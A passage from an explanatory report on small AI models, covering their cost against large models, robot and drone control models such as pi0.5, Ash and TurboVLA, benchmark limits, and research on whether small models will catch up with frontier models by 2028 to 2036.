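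Small models should also be cheaper. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Further training takes only a few GPU-hours, so a firm can correct a fault overnight. As evidence that small models are capable enough, the paper cites Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling.

To replace a large model, the firm starts by recording what its agent already does:

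1. It logs each call to the large model and the answer, leaving out confidential data that it may not keep.
2. It can then discard calls from runs that ended in failure.
3. It trains a small model on the remaining examples of one job.
4. It sends that job to the small model and keeps the large one for open conversation and general reasoning.

If the large model is a commercial one, its owner may forbid the third step.

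The paper discusses the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, and so will do better even on a narrow task. The Fara1.5 results support this, since Microsoft trained all three sizes on the same data and the larger models scored higher on every browser test. Several of NVIDIA's examples compare a new small model with an older large one, which doesn't answer the objection. But a firm doesn't need the best model for every call. If a small model extracts the right date 99.9% of the time, a slightly better one may not be worth ten times the price.

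A stronger objection is that deciding what to do next is not a narrow job. The agents in OS-Omni, for example, had to keep track of several programs and work out what was still missing. NVIDIA's argument is most convincing for agents in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps.

The savings also depend on how heavily the firm uses its hardware, and somebody has to test and update every specialised model.

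NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells gaming cards and robot boards that run small models, and the paper's examples include NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Hymba models and its software for running them. But NVIDIA also sells the data-centre chips that run large models, so it would not clearly benefit from a shift to small ones.

### Using a large model only for the hard tasks

A firm can also try the small model first, check the result and pass the task to a large model if the check fails. The average cost is then:

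cost per task = small model's attempt + check + share passed on × large model's attempt

Microsoft's figures for Fara-7B and the GPT-5 agent allow a rough estimate of the savings. Microsoft's automatic checks wrongly accepted 16.7% of failures and wrongly rejected 18.4% of successes. Microsoft estimates that these checks cost about 2 cents per task with a cheaper model, o4-mini.

| | WebVoyager | WebTailBench |
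|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent for every task | 31.6 cents | 59.5 cents |
| Fara-7B first, GPT-5 if the check fails | 15.7 cents | 43.6 cents |
| Saving | 50% | 27% |
| Tasks where the check accepts a wrong result from Fara-7B | 4% | 10% |

This is a calculation, not a measurement of a working system. The real savings would probably be smaller, because the tasks that Fara-7B fails are harder than average and would take GPT-5 more steps. The approach also works only if the first attempt does no damage. If Fara-7B has already booked the wrong flight, sending the task to GPT-5 doesn't solve the problem.

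Another approach is to have an expensive model plan and a cheap one click. Microsoft built its data system for Fara-7B this way, and the results suggest that clicking also benefits from a stronger model. When Microsoft replaced o4-mini with the stronger o3 as the model operating the browser, success on WebVoyager rose from 37% to 45%. Microsoft estimates that the change raised the cost of that role from 25 to 45 cents per recording.

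Qwen warns that when its model reasons less before each action, it may fail and retry more often, so the whole task can take more time and use more tokens.

There is less evidence about real use than about test scores. On the Hugging Face discussion page for Qwen3.8-27B, one user claims to have used the model to produce 79 baseball highlight clips for a Korean broadcaster during the 2026 Asian Games. Nothing on the page confirms the claim. NVIDIA's paper cites surveys in which more than half of large IT enterprises were using AI agents, but doesn't report how many of those agents ran on small models. Microsoft released Fara1.5 as an experimental preview, with an interface that logs every action and lets the user stop the agent at any time.

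## What can small models do with robots and drones today?

Small models can already control a robot arm well on short tasks if there are recordings of those tasks on the same kind of robot. They fail much more often when the room, the objects or the camera angle changes. Larger models have the same problem, so robots gain more from varied training data than from extra parameters. Most drones that steer themselves use even smaller programs, which recognise images and don't process language.

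### From camera image to movement

A typical vision-language-action model (VLA) has an image encoder, a language backbone and an action module. One example is π0.5, an open-weight model with 3.6 billion parameters from the American company Physical Intelligence.

The image encoder divides each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that describes what is in it. In Intel's tests of π0.5, three cameras each supplied an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the squares are 14 pixels wide, the encoder produces 768 lists for the three images.

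The language backbone is a small language model. It combines the lists with the words of the instruction, which links the squares showing a cup to the word "cup". It doesn't need to write any text here, because the action module uses its intermediate results to produce a batch of movements. Intel ran the action module on a different part of the processor from the rest of the model, and only those intermediate results had to pass between the two.

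The action module in π0.5 uses flow matching. During training, the developer mixes a recorded batch of movements with random numbers, and the model learns which way leads from the random numbers to the recording:

mixture = (1 − t) × random numbers + t × recorded movements

direction to learn = recorded movements − random numbers

*t* varies between 0 and 1, so the model trains on everything from pure noise to an almost finished movement. On the robot, the module starts with random numbers, predicts a direction, moves the numbers a little that way, and repeats. Intel's version does this ten times. If a joint should turn by 8 degrees and the random starting number is −2, the direction is +10, so each of the ten steps adds 1 and the last one reaches 8. The module does this for every joint and every moment in the batch at once.

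Flow matching helps when a task has several good solutions. If the robot passes a cup on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, a model that predicts a single best answer may choose a path in between and knock the cup over. With flow matching, some random starting numbers lead to the left path and others to the right.

Longer batches let the model run less often, but the robot can't respond to a change until the model receives the next images.

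### Ash

Multiverse Computing made Ash by compressing π0.5 and retraining it. Menow reports two versions. Ash-Droid has 1.51 billion parameters and is meant for varied tasks with one arm, while Ash-Libero has 1.46 billion and is meant for moving objects on a worktop. Firms with less than $20 million in annual revenue may use either commercially.

On the 8 GB Jetson board, Ash-Droid takes 230 milliseconds to produce a batch and Ash-Libero takes 221. Each uses about 2.9 GB of memory, close to what the memory formula gives for 1.5 billion parameters at 16 bits. A cup sliding at half a metre per second would move 11.5 centimetres while Ash-Droid was calculating. That delay is short enough for tidying a table but too long for catching a falling object.

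Multiverse announced the model in a Hugging Face post titled *Ash: a leading Physical AI model built for the edge*. EconoTimes gives the success rates from that post, all of them from simulations that Multiverse ran itself:

| Simulated test | Original π0.5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in simulated homes | 20.5% | 30.8% |
| 120 tabletop tasks | 30.6% | 41.8% |
| 20 groups of tasks with changed scenes or instructions | 53.7% | 58.1% |

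Removing more than half of a model's parameters is unlikely to make it better, and Multiverse says that most of the improvement came from training data. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026) gives more detail, though it was written by an AI model and is therefore a weaker source. It reports that Multiverse first gave the full-size π0.5 extra training on simulated data, which raised its score in the simulated homes to 29.9%. Ash-Droid learned from that model and scored 30.8%. In the third test, compression and repair alone left the score almost unchanged, at 53.9%, and further training on varied tasks raised it to 58.1%.

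If those figures are right, compression barely lowered the success rate on these tests. That matters more for cheap hardware than the lead over the original does. A firm that can train a good large robot model could apparently compress it to run on a $399 board with about the same success rate.

The scores may still be somewhat too high because, according to Barlark, Multiverse used the benchmarks themselves to choose which saved version of each model to release. Developers save many versions during training, and the best test score among them is usually partly luck. Even if the scores are accurate, a robot that fails at seven out of ten household tasks is not ready to work in a home. Multiverse says its next step is a controlled comparison on a physical robot.

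### A robot model with 0.2 billion parameters

In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China went further and removed the large language model. They argue that once an instruction names the movement, the robot only needs to connect the words to what the cameras show, which doesn't take a model that can reason or write.

TurboVLA processes the instruction with BERT, a small text model from 2018, and the images with a separate encoder. Six layers then pass information between the text and the images, so that each affects how the model processes the other. A small decoder predicts the whole batch of movements directly, without flow matching.

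Xie and colleagues compared it with larger models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one robot arm. They measured speed and memory use on an RTX 4090 gaming card. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Time per batch | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboVLA | 0.2 billion | 0.9 GB | 31 ms | 97.6% |
| SmolVLA | 0.5 billion | 1.4 GB | 213 ms | 87.3% |
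| VLA-Adapter | 1.5 billion | 4.3 GB | 87 ms | 97.3% |
| π0.5 | 3.4 billion | 7.7 GB | 239 ms | 96.9% |
| OpenVLA | 7.5 billion | 14.9 GB | 203 ms | 76.5% |
| CogVLA | 8.3 billion | 16.1 GB | 116 ms | 97.4% |

Model size explains very little of the difference in these scores, since the smallest model has the highest score and one of the largest has the lowest. But TurboVLA's lead over π0.5 is 14 successes in 2,000 attempts, which could easily be chance.

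On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two robot arms, a version of TurboVLA with 0.4 billion parameters succeeded 88.1% of the time. π0.5 succeeded 79.8% of the time, and a model with 12.4 billion parameters 85.7%.

With faster software, Xie and colleagues cut TurboVLA's time per batch to 7.4 milliseconds. At that speed, they expect the cameras, communication and motors to limit the robot before the model does. They ran it only on the gaming card, so its speed on a cheap board is unknown, although the model's 0.9 GB would fit easily.

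The model loses the ability to plan. Xie and colleagues say that it isn't designed for an order such as "clean the room", which a robot has to break down into smaller jobs. A larger model could break down the order and pass short instructions to the small one. Google's Gemini Robotics line divides the work in a similar way, with one model that reasons about the task and another that produces the movements. In June 2025 Google introduced a version of the second model that runs on the robot itself. Google says this version can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations, but the company has not published its weights.

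NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, with 4 billion parameters, combines more of these functions in one model. LeMagIT's *Cosmos 3 Edge* explains that the Cosmos 3 models can predict what a camera will show after an action, work out which action caused a change, or generate an action to produce a desired result. Developers call such a system a world model. In principle, a robot could use it to compare several movements before making one, but each prediction uses some of a small board's limited computing time.

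### Why a score above 95% can mean little

Many models now score above 95% on the LIBERO benchmark, but they are trained on recordings of the same 40 tasks used to test them. When Xie and colleagues removed the instructions, TurboVLA still completed 68.5% of its attempts. On tasks that vary the object, it completed 99.8% without instructions and 100% with them. The model can apparently identify the task from the scene alone.

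They then replaced each instruction with a code that identified the task but had no meaning as language. The model scored 96.6%, one point below its normal result. A model that scores high on LIBERO may therefore have learned only 40 routines and a way to choose between them.

Harder tests show what happens when the routines no longer fit. π0.5 has results on several:

| Simulated test | What is different | Success of π0.5 |
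|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | almost nothing | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | camera, lighting, layout and four other things | 85.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO | scenes and instructions | 53.7% |
| RoboLab | 120 other tabletop tasks | 30.6% |
| MolmoSpaces | tasks in simulated homes | 20.5% |

The testers used different versions of the model and different software, so the exact differences between their numbers mean little. Software alone can move a score by several points. Barlark notes that the public result for π0.5 on MolmoSpaces is 17.8%, while Multiverse measured 20.5%. But a fall from 97% to 21% is far too large to be explained by such differences in testing.

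The LIBERO-Plus figure comes from ACE Robotics (2026), which was advertising its own world model, Kairos, which scored 89.0. The benchmark varies the camera angle, robot, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object positions. Kairos scored between 95.8 and 97.7 on lighting, noise and background. If all seven count equally, it averaged about 83 on the other four. Changes in how a scene looks seem easier to handle than changes in where things are.

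Earlier models did far worse. In tests published with the benchmark in 2025, moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position could reduce success from about 95% to below 30%, even though a person would hardly notice some of these changes. The models had learned to connect a pattern of pixels with a movement, and when the camera moves, the same pattern calls for a different movement.

Developers can train models to handle such changes. On RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 fell from 82.7% in clean scenes to 76.8% in scenes with random variation. TurboVLA scored 88% in both, probably because ten out of eleven of its training recordings already contained random variation. In Multiverse's tests, extra training also helped most in tasks with moved objects or altered surroundings. Such training makes a model robust to the variations its developers thought to include.

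### Tests on real robots

Xie and colleagues also tried TurboVLA on a real arm with two cameras. The tasks were to pick up a roller, move a playing card, press a stapler and stack three bowls. For each task, people first steered the arm through 65 demonstrations. If a demonstration takes a minute, including putting the objects back, that is about an hour of work per task.

TurboVLA then succeeded in 87.5% of 160 attempts, and π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, did about as well. The results suggest that both models can learn a fixed job quickly. They also provide an outside test of π0.5, since Physical Intelligence didn't run the trials. However, the number of attempts is small, so the 95% interval for TurboVLA's success rate runs from roughly 81 to 92%. The tests also took place on a tabletop and used tasks the arm had practised.

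Errors add up for robots as they do for software agents. A robot that succeeds at each movement 87.5% of the time finishes only about one in four ten-movement jobs if a single failure ruins the job.

*Hugging Face and NXP Show How to Run Robot AI* summarises tests by Hugging Face and the Dutch chip maker NXP on a much cheaper chip. They used 120 recorded demonstrations to train a robot to put a tea bag into a mug, and compared SmolVLA, Hugging Face's small VLA, with ACT, an older and simpler design. ACT took 0.32 seconds per batch and was 89% accurate overall, while SmolVLA took 29.1 seconds and was 47% accurate. SmolVLA's software was not yet optimised, so its time should fall, but the general model had no advantage on this one fixed job.

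It is harder to find out how well models perform without extra training for the job. The Chinese company X Square Robot (2026) tested its open-weight Wall-OSS-0.5 this way on 17 real tasks, giving credit for partly finished ones. The model scored 100 for sorting blocks, 96 for sorting fruit and 82 for tightening a rope, a task it had not seen in training. But it averaged 50.0 on familiar tasks and 53.6 on unfamiliar ones. The press release gives the best results, so several of the others must have been far below 50.

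### Data, hands, wear and safety

Developers can copy text from the internet, but people have to record most robot data in real time. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* reports that π0.5 was trained on more than 10,000 hours of data. One person working full time would need about five years to record that much. The recordings also suit some robots better than others, because different arms and grippers need different motor commands for the same task.

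More training does help. Wall-OSS-0.5's average progress score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 24.2 after 50,000 training steps to 53.6 after 400,000, or about 10 points per doubling. If that rate continued, reaching 90 would take about 13 times as many steps as reaching 53.6 did. This is a rough estimate from two points on a curve that probably flattens. It also doesn't show how much new data would be needed, because a model can train for more steps on the same data.

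The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the number of hours. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that a robot's performance in new places followed a power law in the number of different rooms and objects it had trained with, meaning that each doubling brought a similar proportional improvement but a smaller absolute gain. More demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. A developer with 1,000 hours of data from 100 homes may therefore be better off than one with 5,000 hours from a single laboratory.

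Simulation is the cheapest source of varied training data for robots. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* describes MolmoBot, which the American research institute Ai2 trained without any recordings from real robots. Ai2 built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and 130,000 simulated objects. On a real robot, the model can pick up objects and open drawers and doors. Ranjay Krishna of Ai2 says that greatly varying the scenes, objects and camera conditions narrows the gap between simulation and reality.

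Simulation has limits because a simulator has to calculate how cloth folds or how a wet glass slips, and small errors in the physics lead to wrong movements. In *The most common failure isn't a bad model*, an interview with Isenberg (2026), Richard Ahlfeld of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, traces robot failures mainly to situations missing from the data. He also discusses where synthetic data stops being credible. CoreWeave would profit from more simulation, which gives some reason to trust his caution about it.

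A better model cannot make up for a poor gripper. Many cheap robot arms have a gripper with two stiff fingers and no touch sensors. It can lift a bowl, but the model can detect that the bowl is slipping only when the cameras show it. Even a person would find it difficult to button a shirt with this gripper.

Wear also changes the robot. An arm that moves once every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880 movements a day. As its joints loosen, the same command moves the gripper to a slightly different place, and a knock may turn the camera. This is the kind of change that lowered scores on LIBERO-Plus, and it can happen while the model's weights stay the same. Somebody has to check and adjust the machine, which costs money even if the model was free.

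Safety is the strictest requirement, because a robot can't undo a broken glass or an injured hand. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no such failure. At one minute per attempt, the test takes 50 hours of robot time, and the tester should repeat it after each change to the model. The real-world test of TurboVLA had 160 attempts. A factory can avoid part of the problem by putting the arm behind a fence or limiting its force, but a fence is hardly practical in a home with children.

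### Drones

A drone can fly without a language model. A simple control program keeps it level, and small image-recognition models can find obstacles or follow a person. Consumer camera drones have done this for years. Small models also suit drones because the added weight of a larger computer and its battery would shorten the flight.

Very small models can fly drones extremely well in a narrow setting. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their racing drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions using only onboard computing. Swift had trained in simulation for that one course and, like robot arms, could have failed if the course or lighting had changed.

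In the war in Ukraine, the main reason to put a model on a drone is jamming, which can cut the radio link the pilot needs to steer. Both sides have therefore used drones with software that follows a target the pilot has selected and steers for the last part of the flight. This use is well documented. The software only has to recognise the same object from one image to the next, which is far easier than deciding what to attack.

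There is much less evidence for drones that search for and choose targets on their own. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a captured Russian drone, the V2U, carried a commercial AI computer and could do this. Investigators can identify the onboard computer from wreckage, but it is much harder for them to establish how often the drone found the right target or whether it attacked without a person's approval. Claims that onboard guidance multiplies the number of hits mostly come from people who make or use the drones, and the videos they publish rarely show misses.

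## Will small models keep catching up?

Capability density, a model's ability per parameter, has been doubling about every 3.5 months, but it can't keep doing so for ten years. That would be 34 doublings, after which a model with about 50 parameters would match one that has a trillion today. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the higher of the two storage estimates given earlier, 50 parameters hold about 22 bytes, roughly the length of an email address. A language model's vocabulary usually has more than 100,000 tokens, and 50 parameters couldn't store even one number for each.

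The trend must slow down, probably well before 2036. At the current rate, the trillion-parameter model's ability would fit into 30 billion parameters in a year and a half, small enough for a gaming graphics card. That is at least conceivable for skills, though not for facts. In six years it would fit into 640,000 parameters, which is not conceivable even for skills.

Even a slower trend might be enough for small models to catch up, because that also depends on how fast the frontier moves.

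### Diminishing returns to compute

The main argument for convergence is that each extra dollar of training buys less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard scaling law for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = A × C^−α + L₀

C is the training compute in FLOP, and L₀ is the loss that no model can go below. With their value of 0.155 for α, ten times as much compute removes 30% of the loss above L₀. As a model's loss nears L₀, that 30% becomes a very small reduction.

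They then compare two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every new model, while the rival spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (g_h = 1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (g_a = 2.8 times). After *t* years the gap between them is:

gap = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C₀]^−α − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C₀]^−α

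C₀ is the starting compute and g_i is the yearly growth in the rival's spending. The table applies the formula with these values.

| Years | Meek model's loss above the floor | Rival's loss above the floor | Gap | Rival's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | $70,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $340 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | $113 trillion |

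The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the rival keeps spending more. The rival's last budget is about as large as the world's annual economic output, so the assumption of steady growth has to fail before then. This does little to weaken the argument, because in the paper, halting the rival's growth after five years barely changes the gap.

Measured in time, however, the meek developer keeps falling further behind. By the same formula, its model in year 10 is as good as the rival's was in year 5.2. That is a lag of almost five years, and it grows by nearly six months every year. The two models end up with similar losses because little further improvement is possible.

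Real small models have a much shorter lag because their developers use far more compute than the $1,000 developer. Pre-training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, which is 17,000 times what the $1,000 developer starts with.

The paper also covers someone who runs models but doesn't train them, and who spends a fixed amount per token. Based on providers' falling prices, it assumes this person can run a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year. The gap then closes much faster, and it disappears once the person can afford to run the frontier model. The calculation doesn't include a memory limit, so it doesn't apply to a home user with a 32 GB card.

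The paper's check against real data gave mixed results. On MMLU-Pro, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were furthest behind the best models in 2023 and 2024, then moved much closer. But when open models were grouped by parameter count, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. Under the theory, the gap for models with 7 billion parameters would peak around 2027.

Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that the argument covers newer ways of training, because it assumes that all models learn to predict the same body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that aren't in that text, so the floor may not apply. Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, learning to calculate barely lowers a model's loss, because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic.

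### The answer depends on the measure

The successor paper, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asks which measures of ability lead to convergence. Let P(C) be a model's performance after training with compute C, and let the two developers' effective compute grow by factors of *a* and *b* a year, where *b* is larger. The measure is "meek" if the gap eventually disappears:

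P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

Any measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, is meek, because both models approach the same maximum. If a measure has no maximum, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. On all other measures, which the paper calls "mighty", the frontier model keeps a lead that may grow.

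Two measures of the same agent can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction ε of its steps, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task it can finish with probability *q* is:

steps = log(q) ÷ log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) ÷ ε

The table applies this to a small model and a frontier model that both improve, with the frontier model improving faster.

| | Errors per step | 30-step tasks finished | Longest task finished half the time |
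|---|---|---|---|
| Small model now | 3% | 40% | 23 steps |
| Frontier model now | 1% | 74% | 69 steps |
| Small model later | 0.3% | 91% | 231 steps |
| Frontier model later | 0.03% | 99% | 2,310 steps |

The gap between the models' success rates on the 30-step task shrinks from 34 percentage points to 8, but the gap between the longest tasks they can complete grows from 46 steps to more than 2,000. A firm that wants its invoices paid will soon have little reason to buy the better model, while a firm that wants to hand over a month-long project will have more reason than before.

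Fogelson and colleagues found the same split using data from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take people. The frontier's lead in task length kept growing, while its lead on tasks of fixed length rose and then fell. They call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The mathematical result describes the very long run, and ten years may be too short for it to hold. Under the paper's scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Some frontier methods also stay secret, which slows other developers but doesn't change the long-run result unless shared progress stops completely.

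The theorem assumes that both developers move along the same curve, which is a further problem for a model limited by a home computer's memory. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more detailed scaling law in which one part of the loss depends only on the number of parameters, so more training data cannot reduce it. Better methods can get more out of each parameter, but the evidence on facts suggests that this works poorly for knowledge. A small model could therefore level off far below 100% on a quiz about obscure facts, even though the quiz has a maximum score.

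### The richest developers gain too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when training gets cheaper for everyone. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer invests in computing:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves the first and better algorithms the second.

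Such improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys a better model (the performance effect), so a company already spending $100 million is usually the first to reach new abilities.

If small models gain every new ability ten months after frontier models do, access spreads quickly, but only the leaders have each ability during those ten months.

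The value of that lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain there. In direct competition, a small advantage can decide who wins. There is an obvious limit to how well an agent can book a train ticket, but an agent that bargains against a slightly better one may lose every time.

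### How fast does training get cheaper?

The access effect depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Published estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares several, including a second one from Ho and colleagues, published in 2025. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

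| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Stated range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | prediction of text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | combined benchmark scores |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | combined benchmark scores, 2023–2025 |

MIRI's range is an 80% interval for its overall forecast of 20 times for the following year, while the other ranges are 95% intervals.

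Pre-training Qwen3-8B took an estimated 1.26 million H100-hours. If that requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would be 47,000 H100-hours after three years. It would be 5,800 at a factor of 6, about 300 at a factor of 16, and fewer than six at a factor of 60.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from later training, such as teaching a model to reason. MIRI included those gains and measured catch-up, which is how much less compute later developers need to match a score already reached. Later developers can distil the first model, which means training a new model to imitate it, and these estimates usually count only the new model's compute. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the compute. A developer at the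 frontier has no better model to copy, so it can't save compute this way.

For each score level, MIRI's analyst, Aaron Scher, found the models that had reached it with the least compute up to that time and fitted a line through them. In the full results, most lines rest on fewer than ten models, and the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed ranges from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The median is 16, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement is 57. When Scher removed two unusually inefficient models that a critic had blamed for the results, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44 but the median didn't change, so 16 is the safer figure.

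Both MIRI figures may still be too high. Newer models are more likely to be tuned for the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute by using more each time they answer. Epoch AI's comparison gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

Cheaper training increases the number of firms that can make a good small model, but it doesn't by itself make a good model smaller.

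### Did the gains depend on scale?

These rates may also hide a difference between large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained language models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and undid well-known improvements to see how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes tested made training 7.9 times as efficient together, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times.

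Around 2017, researchers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with Transformers, which process many tokens together. This change became more valuable as the models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The researchers extended these curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and training data for a further factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of only 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly the same period, less than hardware did.

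This extends the curve a long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to 2023 models that used about 10²². The total is also sensitive to small changes in the analysis, and a conference abstract of the same paper gives 6,930. The experiments didn't test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress.

If the finding is right, well-funded developers gained the most from new algorithms. But a small model can come from a large training run. Qwen3-8B was trained with over 100 times as much compute as the 2023 models in the study, so its developer could benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. The finding matters more for a university or small firm that wants to train a model from scratch.

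Researchers may, however, have developed methods for large scale because their compute budgets were growing. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same people might have spent the decade looking for methods that work well at that size. The experiments can't rule this out, because they tested only the methods that researchers adopted.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that the size of the available training runs affects which methods researchers discover. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it calculates that efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute was growing. Most of that slower progress came from one change, the switch to Transformers. Forethought concludes that past rates are weak evidence of what researchers would find if compute stopped growing.

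Some evidence points to continued progress at a modest scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 itself in 2019. The post attributes a factor of about 6 of this drop to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 from other improvements over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Its author, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that better data contributed more than better learning algorithms. This progress is much slower than the catch-up rates, but it doesn't depend on ever larger training runs.

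### What could slow the spread

Most people who run small models rely on a few companies, such as Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA, to publish the weights. If those companies stopped, the models already on people's computers would keep working, but improvement would slow to what others could afford to train. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes one alternative, in which volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet. Start-ups have already used chips on different continents to train models of about 10 billion parameters, the right size for a home computer. In one run, the chips exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. However, the start-ups' models scored worse than others of the same size.

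Frontier developers could also guard their models more closely against distillation. They can hide the model's reasoning, withhold its probabilities and block customers who request suspiciously large numbers of answers. This could matter a great deal, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation is the main reason small models have improved so quickly. But the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the closed ones in early 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can distill the open ones. Guarding the closed models would probably add months to small models' lag, unless the large open models also depend on copying the closed ones.

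Secrecy about methods might hold small models back for longer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Small developers can't easily rediscover such methods if the large ones stop publishing them.

Chip shortages would slow progress both in small models and at the frontier. Kryś and colleagues note that fast memory often makes up almost half the cost of the most advanced chips, and its price has also held back home hardware. If a typical laptop still has 24 GB of memory in 2030, nearly all the improvement in what it can do will have to come from better models of the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that limits on power, capital or economic growth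 could constrain the growth in compute on which algorithmic progress has depended. Small models would then improve more slowly, but they could still catch up if the frontier slowed even more.

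## What are small acting models likely to do by 2028, 2031 and 2036?

By the end of 2028, a model running on a gaming graphics card will probably manage programming tasks that only the best data-centre models could do in early 2026. Robots probably won't do housework reliably in ordinary homes until the mid-2030s.

The forecast below for computer work is this report's own calculation. For robots, the best guides are sales figures, other people's forecasts and the history of self-driving cars.

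### Adding a lag to the frontier

METR gives each AI model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours.

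A model with a 12-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks. In METR's first study, in 2025, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that value, the model finishes 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours, and reaches 95% only on tasks that take less than 25 minutes.

The forecast is one addition:

date for a small model = date for the frontier model + lag

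If the lag is 12 to 24 months, models with a 12-hour horizon would start running on home computers between February 2027 and February 2028. This assumes that a lag measured with benchmark scores also holds for long tasks, that companies keep publishing weights, and that the history of a long task fits into the graphics card's memory. Speed should not be an obstacle. If a task takes a million output tokens, a card that writes 100 tokens per second would finish in under three hours, and the $399 board, at 23 tokens per second, in about 12 hours.

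The range is wider than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI published in 2025 because newer small models seem to be further behind. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4 on the capabilities index, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which came out almost 16 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 145.0 and matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro just over 12 months after that model came out. The scores are uncertain by several points, so either lag could be wrong by several months.

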